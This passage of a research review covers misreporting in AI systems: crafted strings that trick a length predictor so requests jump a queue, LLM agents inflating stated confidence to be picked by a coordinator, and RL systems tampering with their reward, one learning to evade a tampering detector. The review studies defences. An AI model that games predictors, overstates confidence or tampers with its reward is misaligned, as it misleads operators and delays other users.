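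### Text that lowers the prediction

Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026), in *Jumping the Line*, tested whether a user could make a long request look short to TRAIL. Their version of TRAIL used the middle layer for the first prediction as well as the later ones. Shahout had helped develop TRAIL, and Sharif had worked on the check of Decima.

An automated search chose a separate short string of text to add to the end of each request, solely to make the predicted length as low as possible. The search had full access to the internal workings of the model and the predictor, which an ordinary customer of a commercial service would not have. The strings declare nothing false, so they are crafted inputs that exploit the predictor's errors.

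The table shows the average results for four models on 200 requests from Alpaca, a collection of written instructions. The last column gives the share of replies that an AI judge preferred to the collection's own answers.

| Model | Fall in predicted length | Fall in actual length | Replies preferred, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 83% | 1% | 84% → 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% | 12% | 80.5% → 55.5% |
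| Mistral 7B | 77% | 7% | 89% → 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 34% | 93.5% → 63% |

The predictions fell far more than the replies shortened, so the strings misled the predictor. The strings were less effective on requests from UltraChat, a collection of conversations, where average reductions ranged from 7% to 33%. For half of those requests, Qwen's prediction fell by 0.6% or less.

The strings also made the answers worse. Llama 3 8B wrote almost as much as before, but the judge preferred far fewer of its replies. Multiple-choice accuracy was less affected, changing by no more than 3.5 percentage points in three models and falling by 9 points in Mistral.

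Dai and colleagues also tried less aggressive strings from earlier in the search, which lowered Llama 3 8B's predictions by 29% to 62%. With these strings, the judge preferred only 10.5% to 14% of its replies, even fewer than with the full attack.

### How much of the speed-up came from priority

To measure the effect on waiting times, Dai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a single graphics processor. They used five workloads, each with 20 ordinary requests and five to be altered. They ran each workload twice, once with the original text of those five requests and once with the altered text, and kept the order and planned arrival times the same.

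When the server could handle 16 requests at once, the altered requests finished 1.53 times faster on average and moved up about 4.5 places out of 25. The ordinary requests each moved down about one place, and 43% of them took longer than before. At the 95th percentile, the delay was 45%. The average completion time of the ordinary requests did not clearly change.

The altered requests still finished 1.33 times faster when the server had capacity for 64 requests. All 25 requests could run at once, so there was little or no queue to skip. The altered requests probably finished faster because they produced fewer tokens in these tests. Dai and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of priority by changing the text and the prediction independently.

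| What changed | Order of service | Speed-up, 16 at once | Speed-up, 64 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and prediction | Shortest prediction first | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| Text and prediction | Order of arrival | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| Text only | Shortest prediction first | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| Prediction only | Shortest prediction first | 1.10 | 0.99 |

The first row repeats the main test, and the difference between 1.43 and 1.53 shows roughly how much the results vary. With only five workloads, the 95% confidence interval for 1.43 runs from 0.99 to 1.88. The second row shows that altered requests finished sooner even on a server that ignored the predictions. Lowering only the prediction made requests 1.10 times faster at the smaller capacity and had no measurable effect at the larger one.

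In another test, the researchers kept the original text and made every reply exactly 512 tokens long. A lower length prediction moved the five requests up about one place compared with order of arrival, but they finished no sooner.

Much of the 1.53 therefore seems to come from shorter replies, which users can also get by asking for them. When Dai and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for brief but complete answers, the average length fell from 455 to 315 tokens, and the judge preferred 90.5% of the replies, a higher share than for the original requests. Asking for brevity is not a misreport, because the job really is shorter.

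The measured times also start when the user submits the request, so they leave out the search that produces each string. But at most nine requests could be waiting for one of the 16 places. The experiment did not test a busy public server with hundreds of requests in the queue, where priority could help more.

### A weak predictor and a better one

The predictor in these tests was poor even on requests that no one had manipulated. Dai and colleagues had trained it on the answers in the Alpaca collection, which were much shorter than the replies the models wrote. For Llama 3 8B, it predicted an average of 105 tokens when the actual average was 455. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was only 0.15, so serving requests shortest-first was not much better than serving them in random order.

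The researchers then trained a second predictor on 2,000 of Llama 3 8B's own replies. On new requests, its average error was 49 tokens and the correlation rose to 0.91. The attack still lowered its average prediction from 416 to 48 tokens, but the average reply shortened only from 426 to 346 tokens. As with the linear model of Hennessy and Goodhart, accuracy on honest requests did not protect the predictor from manipulation. The researchers report no waiting times for this predictor, so the effect of the attack on a server with accurate predictions is unknown.

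However, a better predictor would make an audit more useful. The server can count the tokens in every finished reply and compare the count with its prediction. With the first predictor, replies to honest requests exceeded the prediction by 350 tokens on average, so a reply to an altered request would not stand out. With the second, the reply to an average altered request would exceed it by about 300 tokens, compared with about 10 for an honest request. One overrun is weak evidence of tampering because reply lengths vary so much, but an operator could lower the priority of users whose replies repeatedly overrun, an approach much like the trust scores proposed for supercomputers.

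TRAIL also corrects some of the error by updating its predictions during a reply. Dai and colleagues compared predictions for 141 pairs of original and altered requests whose replies both reached 256 tokens. The predictions for the altered requests were 95 tokens lower than for the originals at the start, 45 lower after 64 tokens and 20 lower after 256.

But TRAIL's limit on interruptions could help the attacker, because the limit depends on the first prediction. With the default setting, other requests can interrupt a request during its first 84 tokens if its first prediction is 105 tokens, but only during its first 12 if the prediction is 15.

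An attacker without access to the server's model could prepare the string on another one. Strings made for Llama 3 8B lowered Mistral's predictions by 59% on average, compared with 75% for strings made for Mistral itself. Strings made for Mistral lowered Llama 3 8B's predictions by 25%. These tests measured predictions and reply lengths but not waiting times. The two predictors also had the same design and training data, and a commercial server's predictor might differ more.

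### Floors and coarse groups

Dai and colleagues tested two defences that change the predictions before the scheduler uses them. A floor raises every prediction below a minimum to that minimum. Grouping rounds each prediction up to the next multiple of a fixed interval. With an interval of 128 tokens, an altered request predicted at 15 tokens and an honest one predicted at 105 both count as 128.

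The table gives the results with 16 requests at once. The researchers tested floors and groups in separate batches, so each has its own starting point.

| Defence | Speed-up of altered requests | Delay at the 95th percentile of ordinary requests | Ordinary requests delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1.43 | 35% | 37% |
| Floor of 80 tokens | 1.36 | 26% | 27% |
| Floor of 120 tokens | 1.20 | 22% | 59% |
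| No grouping | 1.42 | 43% | 55% |
| Groups of 32 tokens | 1.42 | 38% | 51% |
| Groups of 64 tokens | 1.35 | 21% | 40% |
| Groups of 128 tokens | 1.25 | 13% | 44% |

The strictest version of each defence reduced the speed-up to about 1.22, the value measured when the server ignored predictions. The remaining speed-up probably comes mainly from shorter replies, which no change to the predictions can prevent.

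The higher floor seemed to delay more of the ordinary requests, though it made the worst delays smaller. The last column counts any increase in time, however small. It's a rough guide at best, because it varied between 37% and 55% across three batches of the same test without a defence. The grouping results are more reliable because they average three runs of each workload.

Both defences work by discarding information. A floor of 120 tokens also gives many honest requests the same value, because their average prediction was only 105. In the tests this did little harm. With 16 requests at once and no attack, ordinary requests even finished 2% to 3% sooner with a floor than without one, though that may only reflect how inaccurate the first predictor was. If predictions were accurate, treating a 10-token reply and a 120-token reply as equal would give up more of the benefit of shortest-first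 service. Grouping also leaves an incentive to lower predictions at each boundary, where a change from 130 to 128 tokens moves a request ahead by a whole group.

Some schedulers limit how long a request can wait, whatever its predicted length. *Clairvoyant* (2026), a program that orders requests before they reach a server, uses a timeout of three times the average processing time of a short request. The scheduler in *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* multiplies a waiting request's score by 0.9 every 30 seconds and serves the lowest score first. At that rate, a request with a score of 105 would need more than nine minutes to overtake a new one with a score of 15. Lowering scores this way prevents endless waiting but would leave an attacker most of the advantage in a short queue.

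Dai and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, training the predictor on altered requests or checking whether its prediction changes sharply when the server slightly changes the text.

### Hints to NVIDIA's Dynamo server

A client of Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running language models across many processors, can attach "agent hints" to each request that state how urgent it is and how long its reply should be. *Full-Stack Optimizations for Agentic Inference with Dynamo* (Dhanani and Kosec, 2026) explains that the software running an AI coding assistant has information about whether a person is waiting and whether a request is a quick lookup or a long piece of writing, but without hints the server receives only text.

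| Hint | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Priority | The request's place in Dynamo's queue, its place in the queue of the program running the model, and how long that program keeps its stored results |
| Strict priority | The request's tier in Dynamo's queue, where a higher tier always goes first |
| Expected output length | Dynamo's estimate of how busy each machine will be, which affects where it sends requests |

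The operator must switch on each of these effects separately. Even then, priority matters only when requests have to wait, according to NVIDIA's *Prioritize Requests*. Under one queueing rule, Dynamo treats a high-priority request as if it had arrived earlier. Under another, described in NVIDIA's *Configuration and Tuning*, it scores each request by adding 1 to the priority boost and dividing by the number of tokens in the prompt. A 5,000-token prompt with a boost of 9 scores 0.002, so it goes ahead of a 1,000-token prompt with no boost, which scores 0.001.

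Dynamo counts the prompt's tokens itself but accepts the priority from the client, which can send a higher number without penalty. Dhanani and Kosec report that, when memory was moderately short, one NVIDIA team cut the median wait for the first token by up to 63% by tagging urgent requests. A false tag might bring a similar gain, though none of these sources reports that anyone has sent one.

In an experimental mode, Dynamo reduces its estimate of a reply's load as the reply approaches the output length the client stated. If a client declared 100 tokens for a 1,000-token reply, the machine generating it would soon look less busy than it was. Dynamo might then send that machine more work, slowing the client's own reply. Overstating the length could steer other requests away from the machine. Dynamo, unlike TRAIL, therefore seems to reward overstating the length rather than understating it,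 but NVIDIA gives no measurements of either effect.

### Who may set the hints

NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Guidelines* assume that outside clients reach Dynamo only through a gateway that verifies who they are. Verifying the sender does not show whether a request is urgent, and NVIDIA's guide to priorities describes no check for urgency. Trusting the hints is reasonable if one company runs both the server and the software that sends them. If several teams or customers share the server, each has a reason to mark all its requests urgent. Once they all do, the priorities no longer distinguish between requests, as when all three owners in the earlier queue declared 1 minute.

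The operator can make Dynamo ignore these hints. The operator could also have the gateway set priorities according to what each customer has paid for. Dynamo uses the priorities in a request's headers over those in its body, so the gateway could override the client's priorities by replacing the headers.

Dynamo can also let a client ask for a general class of service but choose the queue itself, by measuring how much of the prompt it has not already processed. NVIDIA designed this so that a client can't avoid the measurement by naming one of the queues Dynamo chooses from.

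A built-in predictor replaces the client's priority with one that is higher when the expected reply is shorter. It learns from earlier replies in the same session and from the length of the prompt, so a string designed to mislead TRAIL would have no special effect on its first prediction. The client's strict priority still applies in Dynamo's own queue.

A client could mislead the predictor by sending a few trivial requests before a long one, just as a user could mislead run-time predictions based on their last two jobs. The client also supplies the session's identifier. According to NVIDIA, if the identifier is missing, Dynamo predicts from the prompt length and the replies of all sessions. A client with a history of long replies could therefore omit the identifier to avoid a prediction based on its own history. An operator could prevent this by linking the history to the customer identity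 that the gateway has verified.

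## AI agents that overstate their confidence

An AI agent can call any answer certain, just as a Dynamo client can mark any request urgent. When several agents work on the same question, a coordinator program decides whose work gets further attention or computation, and the agents' stated confidence is a convenient guide. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to that stated confidence when the coordinator uses it to pick agents.

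In the main test, six agents each searched for web documents relevant to a query and stated the probability that their results were relevant. The coordinator used the documents from the two agents that stated the highest probabilities. An agent that overstates its probability can therefore displace one with a better document.

An operator cannot detect overstated confidence by checking one answer. If an agent believes its document has a 60% chance of being relevant but reports 70%, an audit will find the document relevant or irrelevant, and either result is consistent with both numbers. The operator can instead pay the agent for accuracy under a rule that gives it the highest expected payment for reporting 60%.

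### How the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score is a common proper scoring rule. In the version that Zhou and colleagues use, it pays 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the answer turns out to be right and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that believes 60% can expect these payments:

| Report | Payment if relevant | Payment if irrelevant | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
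| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |

For an agent with belief q, the average payment is

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

The agent's report affects only the last term, so an agent that exaggerates by d loses d² on average. If the operator multiplies the score by a weight η, the agent loses η × d² on average.

### Why the score fails at a cutoff

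The Brier score keeps an agent honest if the score is all it gets. When the coordinator also picks the agents with the highest reports, an agent that passes the cutoff gains a fixed benefit b, however narrowly it passes. Exaggerating then pays when

b > η × d².

Suppose the weight is 1, the benefit of passing is 0.02, and an agent must exaggerate by 0.1 to pass the cutoff. The agent loses 0.01 by exaggerating and receives 0.02 for passing, a net gain of 0.01. A weight above 2 would deter this agent, but one that needs to exaggerate by only 0.01 would still gain unless the weight were above 200. No weight deters every agent, because an agent can always be closer to the cutoff.

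Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models exaggerate in practice. They built two agents on each of three models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro). They fixed each agent's document, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model for a final number under different payment terms. The table covers 200 queries, with 1,200 reports for each set of terms.

| Terms | Average change in confidence | Agents below the cutoff that passed it |
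|---|---|---|
| No reward | Baseline | 0% |
| Reward for being picked | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Reward for being picked, plus Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

Both increases are much larger than chance would explain. The coordinator had only two places, so it could not have picked every agent that passed the cutoff. The percentages must therefore refer to the cutoff before any agent inflated its confidence.

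In these tests the benefit and the weight were both 1. By the formula, an agent would have gained from any exaggeration of less than 1 that got it picked, so almost half the agents below the cutoff missed a possible gain under the Brier score. In a separate test, agents could check a table of the average payoff from each possible report, and 75.3% of them passed the cutoff under the same terms. They also saw the other agents' reports, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, the Brier score may have looked more effective in the first tests because some agents did not work out that they could gain by exaggerating.

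To measure the damage, the researchers had a program choose the report that maximized each agent's reward. The quality of search results, on a standard scale from 0 to 1, was 0.453 with honest reports, 0.328 with the Brier score and 0.274 with only a reward for being picked. In a second task, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 database faults and competed for two places. The coordinator's picks succeeded in 90.7% of cases with honest reports, 62.7% with the Brier score and 50.0% with only the reward for being picked.

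Agents with accurate beliefs were no safer. DeepSeek's initial confidence had an average squared error of 0.138, compared with more than 0.5 for the Qwen models. But under the Brier score, the program changed DeepSeek's reports by an average of 0.668 and the others' by about 0.2, probably because DeepSeek's honest reports were often further below the cutoff.

Accurate probabilities do not guarantee a good selection either. When Zhou and colleagues applied a method in which agents revise their confidence together, the average squared error of all the beliefs fell from 0.414 to 0.198, but the quality of the search results from honest reports also fell, from 0.453 to 0.364. The coordinator needs to rank agents by how likely they are to be right, and a revision can reduce the average error while making that ranking worse.

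### Two ways to remove the incentive

The simplest remedy is for the operator to cancel the benefit of being picked. If being picked by the coordinator is worth 0.02 to an agent, the operator deducts 0.02, so only the Brier score influences the agent's report. Zhou and colleagues take this method, called compensated scoring, from a 2011 paper by Boutilier.

Their own method, audited pivot scoring, adds two more terms:

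1. *Compensation.* The operator deducts the benefit of being picked, as in compensated scoring.
2. *Credit for results.* If an audit finds that a picked agent's answer was right, the operator pays the agent the value of the place it held.
3. *Pivot charge.* The agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others, calculated from their reports. With a single place, this is the value of the place multiplied by the best rival's reported probability.
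4. *Brier score.* The operator pays this for every audited answer, including those of agents it did not pick.

The operator audits a random share of answers, 30% by default, chosen without regard to the reports. It divides the credit and the Brier payment for each audited answer by that share, so the agent receives about 3.3 times the normal amount. The agent receives neither for an unaudited answer. On average, agents receive the same amount as if the operator had checked every answer.

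Suppose there is one place, worth 1, and the best rival reports 0.65. An agent whose confidence is 0.60 would lose the place by reporting honestly but win it by reporting 0.70. The table shows how the false report changes the agent's average payoff.

| | Brier score only | Compensated scoring | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of being picked | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Compensation | None | −0.02 | −0.02 |
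| Credit for results | None | None | +0.60 |
| Pivot charge | None | None | −0.65 |
| Brier score | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Total | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

The credit and the pivot charge together leave the agent 0.05 worse off, which is exactly what the coordinator loses by using a document with a 60% chance of being relevant instead of one with a 65% chance.

Without the Brier score, these two terms would lead to the right choice of agent but would not ensure that agents report their true beliefs. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could report anything from 0.01 to 0.36 and receive the same payoff. Adding the Brier score makes the true belief the single best report.

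Both methods are strategy-proof for agents that care only about their average payoff, but they differ in how much an agent loses by displacing a better one. If the gap between the agent's belief and the rival's report falls to a tenth of its size, the combined effect of the credit and the charge in audited pivot scoring also shrinks to a tenth, but the Brier penalty for just passing the rival shrinks to a hundredth. Audited pivot scoring therefore protects better against small exaggerations near the cutoff.

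### Where the simpler rule did better

Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on language-model agents that could see the table of payoffs but still chose their own reports.

| | Brier score only | Compensated scoring | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from initial confidence | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents below the cutoff that passed it | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries with the same selection as under honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
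| Agents that chose a best-paying report | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |

Audited pivot scoring let fewer agents pass the cutoff, but compensated scoring preserved the honest selection more often, by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 12.5). The selection can also change when a picked agent understates its confidence or when the two picked agents swap places.

The agents could usually find the honest report when a table showed that it earned the highest reward. These results do not establish that agents would be honest without the table, because Zhou and colleagues tested unaided agents only with no reward, with a reward for being picked, and with that reward plus the Brier score.

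Audited pivot scoring, the more complex rule, did better than compensated scoring when a program chose the reports based on payoffs that contained random errors. With errors of about 0.05, agents' reports changed the selection in 11.2% of cases under audited pivot scoring and 18.6% under compensated scoring. Larger payments explain little of this difference. Raising the weight in compensated scoring to 1.43, so that its payoffs varied as much as those of audited pivot scoring, reduced its rate only to 17.2%. Compensated scoring matched the rate of audited pivot scoring only at a weight of about 8, which makes the variance caused by auditing the Brier score 64 times as large.

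An operator whose agents can calculate their payoffs exactly does not need the extra terms. If agents can only estimate their payoffs, audited pivot scoring makes a given error less harmful. However, the language models missed the best-paying report about twice as often under that method, which may cancel the advantage.

### What the guarantees assume

Both methods require the operator to know how much being picked is worth to an agent. When the operator's figure was off by 5%, the selection matched the honest one in 46.5% of cases under audited pivot scoring and about 15% under compensated scoring, down from 100% for both. Being picked was worth 1 in these tests, so when the operator took back 5% too little, agents kept a benefit of 0.05. Under compensated scoring with a weight of 1, an agent then gains from any exaggeration below about 0.22 that gets it picked. Under audited pivot scoring,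 an agent would gain only if it needed to exaggerate by less than about 0.05 to be picked. If the operator takes back too much, agents just above the cutoff gain by understating their confidence.

A company that runs all the agents can define how much an agent benefits from being picked. When an outside firm gains readers or customers because its agent is picked, that benefit is much harder to know, and Zhou and colleagues exclude such external benefits from their guarantee.

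The operator must also be able to check whether an answer was right, even when it has no other reason to. Auditing fewer answers saves work but makes payments vary more. At an audit rate of 10%, each audited payment is ten times the normal amount. At this rate, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing in the web task and 30 times as high in the database task. In more than half of the rounds, the operator audited none of the six agents. The proof covers only agents that are indifferent to variation in their payments.

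The proof also treats every round separately and assumes that agents do not cooperate. Suppose the agent with a belief of 0.60 and its rival with a belief of 0.65 belong to the same firm. If the rival reports 0.40, it loses the place and a little of its Brier score, which lowers its payoff by 0.11 on average. The first agent, which would otherwise have received nothing, then wins the place at a charge of 0.40 and gains 0.20. The firm gains about 0.09 overall, and the coordinator uses the worse document.

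Finally, each agent's answer is fixed before the agent states its confidence, so the methods do nothing to stop an agent from writing an answer that will mislead the auditor.

### Why some agents lie and others don't

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, agents built on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submitted rankings of the partners they wanted. The prompts described each matching rule but didn't indicate whether honesty was the best strategy.

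| Rule | Strategy-proof for the agents submitting rankings | Truthful rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship, in which agents choose in random order | Yes | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance, in which matches stay provisional until the end | Yes | 95% |
| Top trading cycles, in which agents trade priorities | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini |
| EADA, a modified form of deferred acceptance | No | 87% |
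| Boston mechanism | No | Much lower than under the other rules |

The figures for deferred acceptance and EADA come from two markets in which an agent could gain by misreporting under EADA. In comparable experiments, only about 55% of people were truthful under deferred acceptance and about 70% under EADA.

The agents were mostly truthful under strategy-proof rules and often misreported under the Boston mechanism, with some exceptions. Gemini was less truthful under top trading cycles, where lying could not help, than under EADA, where it sometimes could. Agents were also slightly less truthful when the prompt described the same market as a job market rather than as a choice of schools or nurseries.

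Another experiment found no effect from promised rewards. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) gave agents 60 tasks, such as finding a common time in several calendars. Half of the prompts added that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. With the same model and computing budget, the success rate was 90.0% without this message and 86.7% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). Giving the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowing a retry raised success on the calendar tasks from 60% to 100%.

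Su concludes that a message is an incentive only if it changes what the agent can do or what it receives. But in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the payments to unaided agents were also only described in a prompt, and confidence still rose by 0.218.

The difference may come from what the agents could change. Any agent can state a higher number and easily see that this improves its chance of being picked, but a promised bonus does not make a model better at comparing calendars. Su's agents could have lied by claiming success after a failure, but the two groups with the fixed model failed only 14 times in total and falsely claimed success once. The experiment also could not detect much improvement in performance, since agents solved every task in three of the four categories. It is therefore weak evidence that agents ignore incentives.

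How easily an agent can spot a profitable lie would also explain much of the matching results. Under the Boston mechanism, an agent that lists a popular first choice risks losing its second choice too, so the benefit of a safer ranking is fairly clear. EADA and top trading cycles are harder to follow, and agents may misreport because they misunderstand them. Some agents also named the matching rules and the best strategies under them without prompting, which suggests that they had learned them from published work. An operator that introduces a new payment rule could not count on agents having such knowledge.

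None of these experiments tested that explanation directly, and they used different models, tasks and rewards. They also don't show why a model exaggerates. A model told that it earns points only if the coordinator picks it may interpret this as an instruction to state a high number, without weighing what it would gain by lying. Researchers could test this by keeping the rewards the same and telling some agents that their reports must be accurate.

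### Users who mislead their own agents

An agent that accurately reports its beliefs can still pass on false information from its user. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies software agents that compete repeatedly on behalf of their users. Each user gives its agent the information it needs, such as a firm's production cost. The agents then learn from experience until none could have earned noticeably more by always taking the same action.

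Users can sometimes gain by misreporting to such agents, even though the agents work for them. Kolumbus and Nisan show this with an example of two firms, scaled up here to rounder numbers. The market price is $100 minus $1 for each unit the firms produce, and each unit costs either firm $50 to make.

| Costs declared to the agents | Units made by A and B | Price | A's true profit | B's true profit |
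|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both $50 (true) | 16.7 and 16.7 | $66.70 | $278 | $278 |
| A $37.50, B $50 | 25 and 12.5 | $62.50 | $313 | $156 |
| Both $40 | 20 and 20 | $60 | $200 | $200 |

If firm A understates its cost, its agent produces too much. This would lower A's profit to $208 if B's agent did not react. But B's agent learns that it now earns more by producing less, and A's profit ends up higher than when it was honest. B has the same incentive to lie. When both declare a cost of $40, neither firm can gain by changing its declaration alone, and both are worse off than if they had told the truth.

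Both agents acted correctly given the costs they received. Firm A gained because it could foresee how B's agent would respond, while its own agent only learned from past results. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that users have a similar incentive to misreport in a broader class of games, whenever a user could do better by committing to an action before the others respond.

A strategy-proof rule does not necessarily remove this incentive. Honest bidding is always the best choice in a single second-price auction, like the one Dana won for a slot on a machine. But in a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan found that when learning agents bid in these auctions repeatedly, users can gain by misstating their values to the agents. In repeated first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid and honest bidding is not the best strategy, users did better to tell their agents the truth.

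The coordinator faces a similar risk if outside firms supply its agents. A publisher could give its agent a false record showing that the publisher's earlier documents were nearly always relevant. The agent would then estimate that the publisher's next document was probably relevant, and report that estimate honestly. Under audited pivot scoring, the agent would lose payments on average, but the publisher might accept that loss to gain readers. Training the agent to report honestly would not help, because its report would already match its estimate.

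## Learning systems that can corrupt their own reward

The agents that overstated their confidence were responding to payment terms described in a prompt. A system can also learn to misreport while its operator is training it. In reinforcement learning, the operator lets a system try actions and adjusts it to favour those that earn a high reward. The reward is a number from a sensor, a program or another learned model. If the system's actions can distort that number, the system can misreport without intending to deceive.

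*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites a boat-racing game in which a system learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. The system lost every race, but training reinforced the circling because it scored well.

### True and observed reward

Everitt and colleagues give every state, meaning every situation the system can be in, two rewards:

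observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

The true reward measures what the designers want. The corruption function, C, turns it into the reward that the system receives, and can differ from state to state. In states where the reward works properly, C leaves the true reward unchanged.

Suppose a household robot can spend its time in three places, and the water in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor.

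| Place | True reward per step | Observed reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Living room | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shower | 0 | 1 |

A robot trained on the observed reward stays in the shower once it has tried all three places. Over 100 steps, the sensor records a total reward of 100, but the true total is 0. The kitchen would have earned 90, so the robot's regret is 90. More visits would average out random noise, but they would not correct this error because the sensor gives the same false reading in the shower every time.

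### Why the readings are not enough

A more cautious robot could treat the reward as evidence of what the designers want, and come to distrust the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that this cannot work without some assumption about the corruption, because for any set of true rewards, the opposite set can produce exactly the same readings.

| Place | Observed reward in both cases | True reward, faulty shower reading | True reward, mirror image |
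|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the mirror-image case, the shower reading is correct and the other two are false. The robot can't tell the cases apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two cases always add up to 1 per step. If it stays in the kitchen, it does as well as possible in the first case but falls 0.9 short in the second. If it stays in the shower, the reverse happens. Its safest choice is to split its time equally between the two rooms, which leaves it 0.45 short in either case.

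That is half of 0.9. Under the general theorem, if every form of corruption is possible, no learning method can have a worst-case regret below half that of the worst method.

Limiting the number of faults is not enough to solve the problem. Suppose the robot knows that its sensor fails in at most two of ten rooms. Everitt and colleagues show that even a robot designed to maximise expected true reward can miss 90% of the reward it could have received, because it can't tell from the readings where the sensor fails.

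### Evidence from other states

The robot can learn the reward for standing in the shower only while it is there, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues call learning "decoupled" when a system can also get evidence about a state from elsewhere. For instance, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless.

Suppose that faults depend on where the robot is and not on which place it asks about, and that at most q places are faulty. The robot can then learn the true reward of any place that it can ask about from either

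- one place that it knows to be free of faults, or
- more than 2q places.

If at most one place is faulty, the robot can determine the right value for the shower by checking it from three places. It gets 0 in the living room, 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. The right value must be 0, because both the living room and the kitchen would have to be faulty for 0 to be wrong. With only two places and conflicting values, the robot could not determine which was right.

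Careful human evaluations can meet the first condition if the robot receives them in a laboratory where its sensors are known to work. Stories and other texts about human values can meet the second, since a system can read about the same situation in many places. Watching a person act is less reliable because it mainly gives evidence about states a few steps away. None of these sources helps if the evaluator makes the same mistake everywhere, since all the evidence would then support the same wrong value.

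Without such evidence, the operator can still limit the damage by having the system choose at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Everitt and colleagues call this quantilisation. With a threshold of 0.5, the household robot would pick each of its three places a third of the time and earn an average of 0.5 instead of 0. The method works best when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

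Everitt and colleagues simulated this on a grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and up to four good tiles worth 0.9. A standard learning method earned a true reward of 0.03 or less per step. Depending on the threshold, quantilisation earned an average of 0.67 to 0.77 with four good tiles and 0.05 to 0.38 with only one. Results varied greatly between runs because an agent that happened to choose the corrupt tile stayed there.

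### Judging an action the system did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied decoupling to single actions. At every step, the system draws two actions independently from its current behaviour. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score how good the overall consequences of the other would be. Training uses the score only to make the scored action more or less likely.

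Suppose a system can either work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or tamper, which the supervisor scores at 0. Tampering adds 10 to the score received at that step. The system currently tampers half the time.

| Action judged | Average score if it is also the action taken | Average score under decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In the ordinary method, tampering raises its own score. Under decoupled approval, tampering raises the scores for work and tampering equally, so the score for work stays 1 higher however often the system tampers. This holds even if the supervisor doesn't recognise tampering.

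The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score whichever action the system asks about. If tampering added 10 only to questions about tampering, tampering would score an average of 5 and work would score 1. Training would then favour tampering whenever the system already tampered in more than 10% of steps. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption break this assumption. They also assume that the supervisor can correctly judge an action's long-term consequences.

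Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where systems collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, so a system could change its own feedback by pushing the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
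|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Feedback that the system could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

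Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from training on approval. Such a system looks only one step ahead, so it tampered when it came across the blocks but didn't seek them out. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by half or more. With policy gradients, the tampering rate matched that of a system that had nothing to gain from touching the blocks.

The detector caught every episode of tampering by a system trained without it. But a new system, trained with the detector's output as part of its reward, learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

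Uesato and colleagues ran most methods only twice. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards rather than from a human supervisor. The experiment therefore showed that decoupling could work with the neural networks of 2020 if the supervisor was almost ideal.

### Honesty that training does not reward

Language models also report on their own work, for instance by stating whether they solved a problem. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to such statements when the reward ignores them. They taught small models to admit failed attempts at an arithmetic puzzle, then continued training them with a reward only for correct solutions. They repeated the same training many times.

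| Runs | Puzzles solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| 20 runs of OLMo-2-1B | 38–49% | 7–90% |
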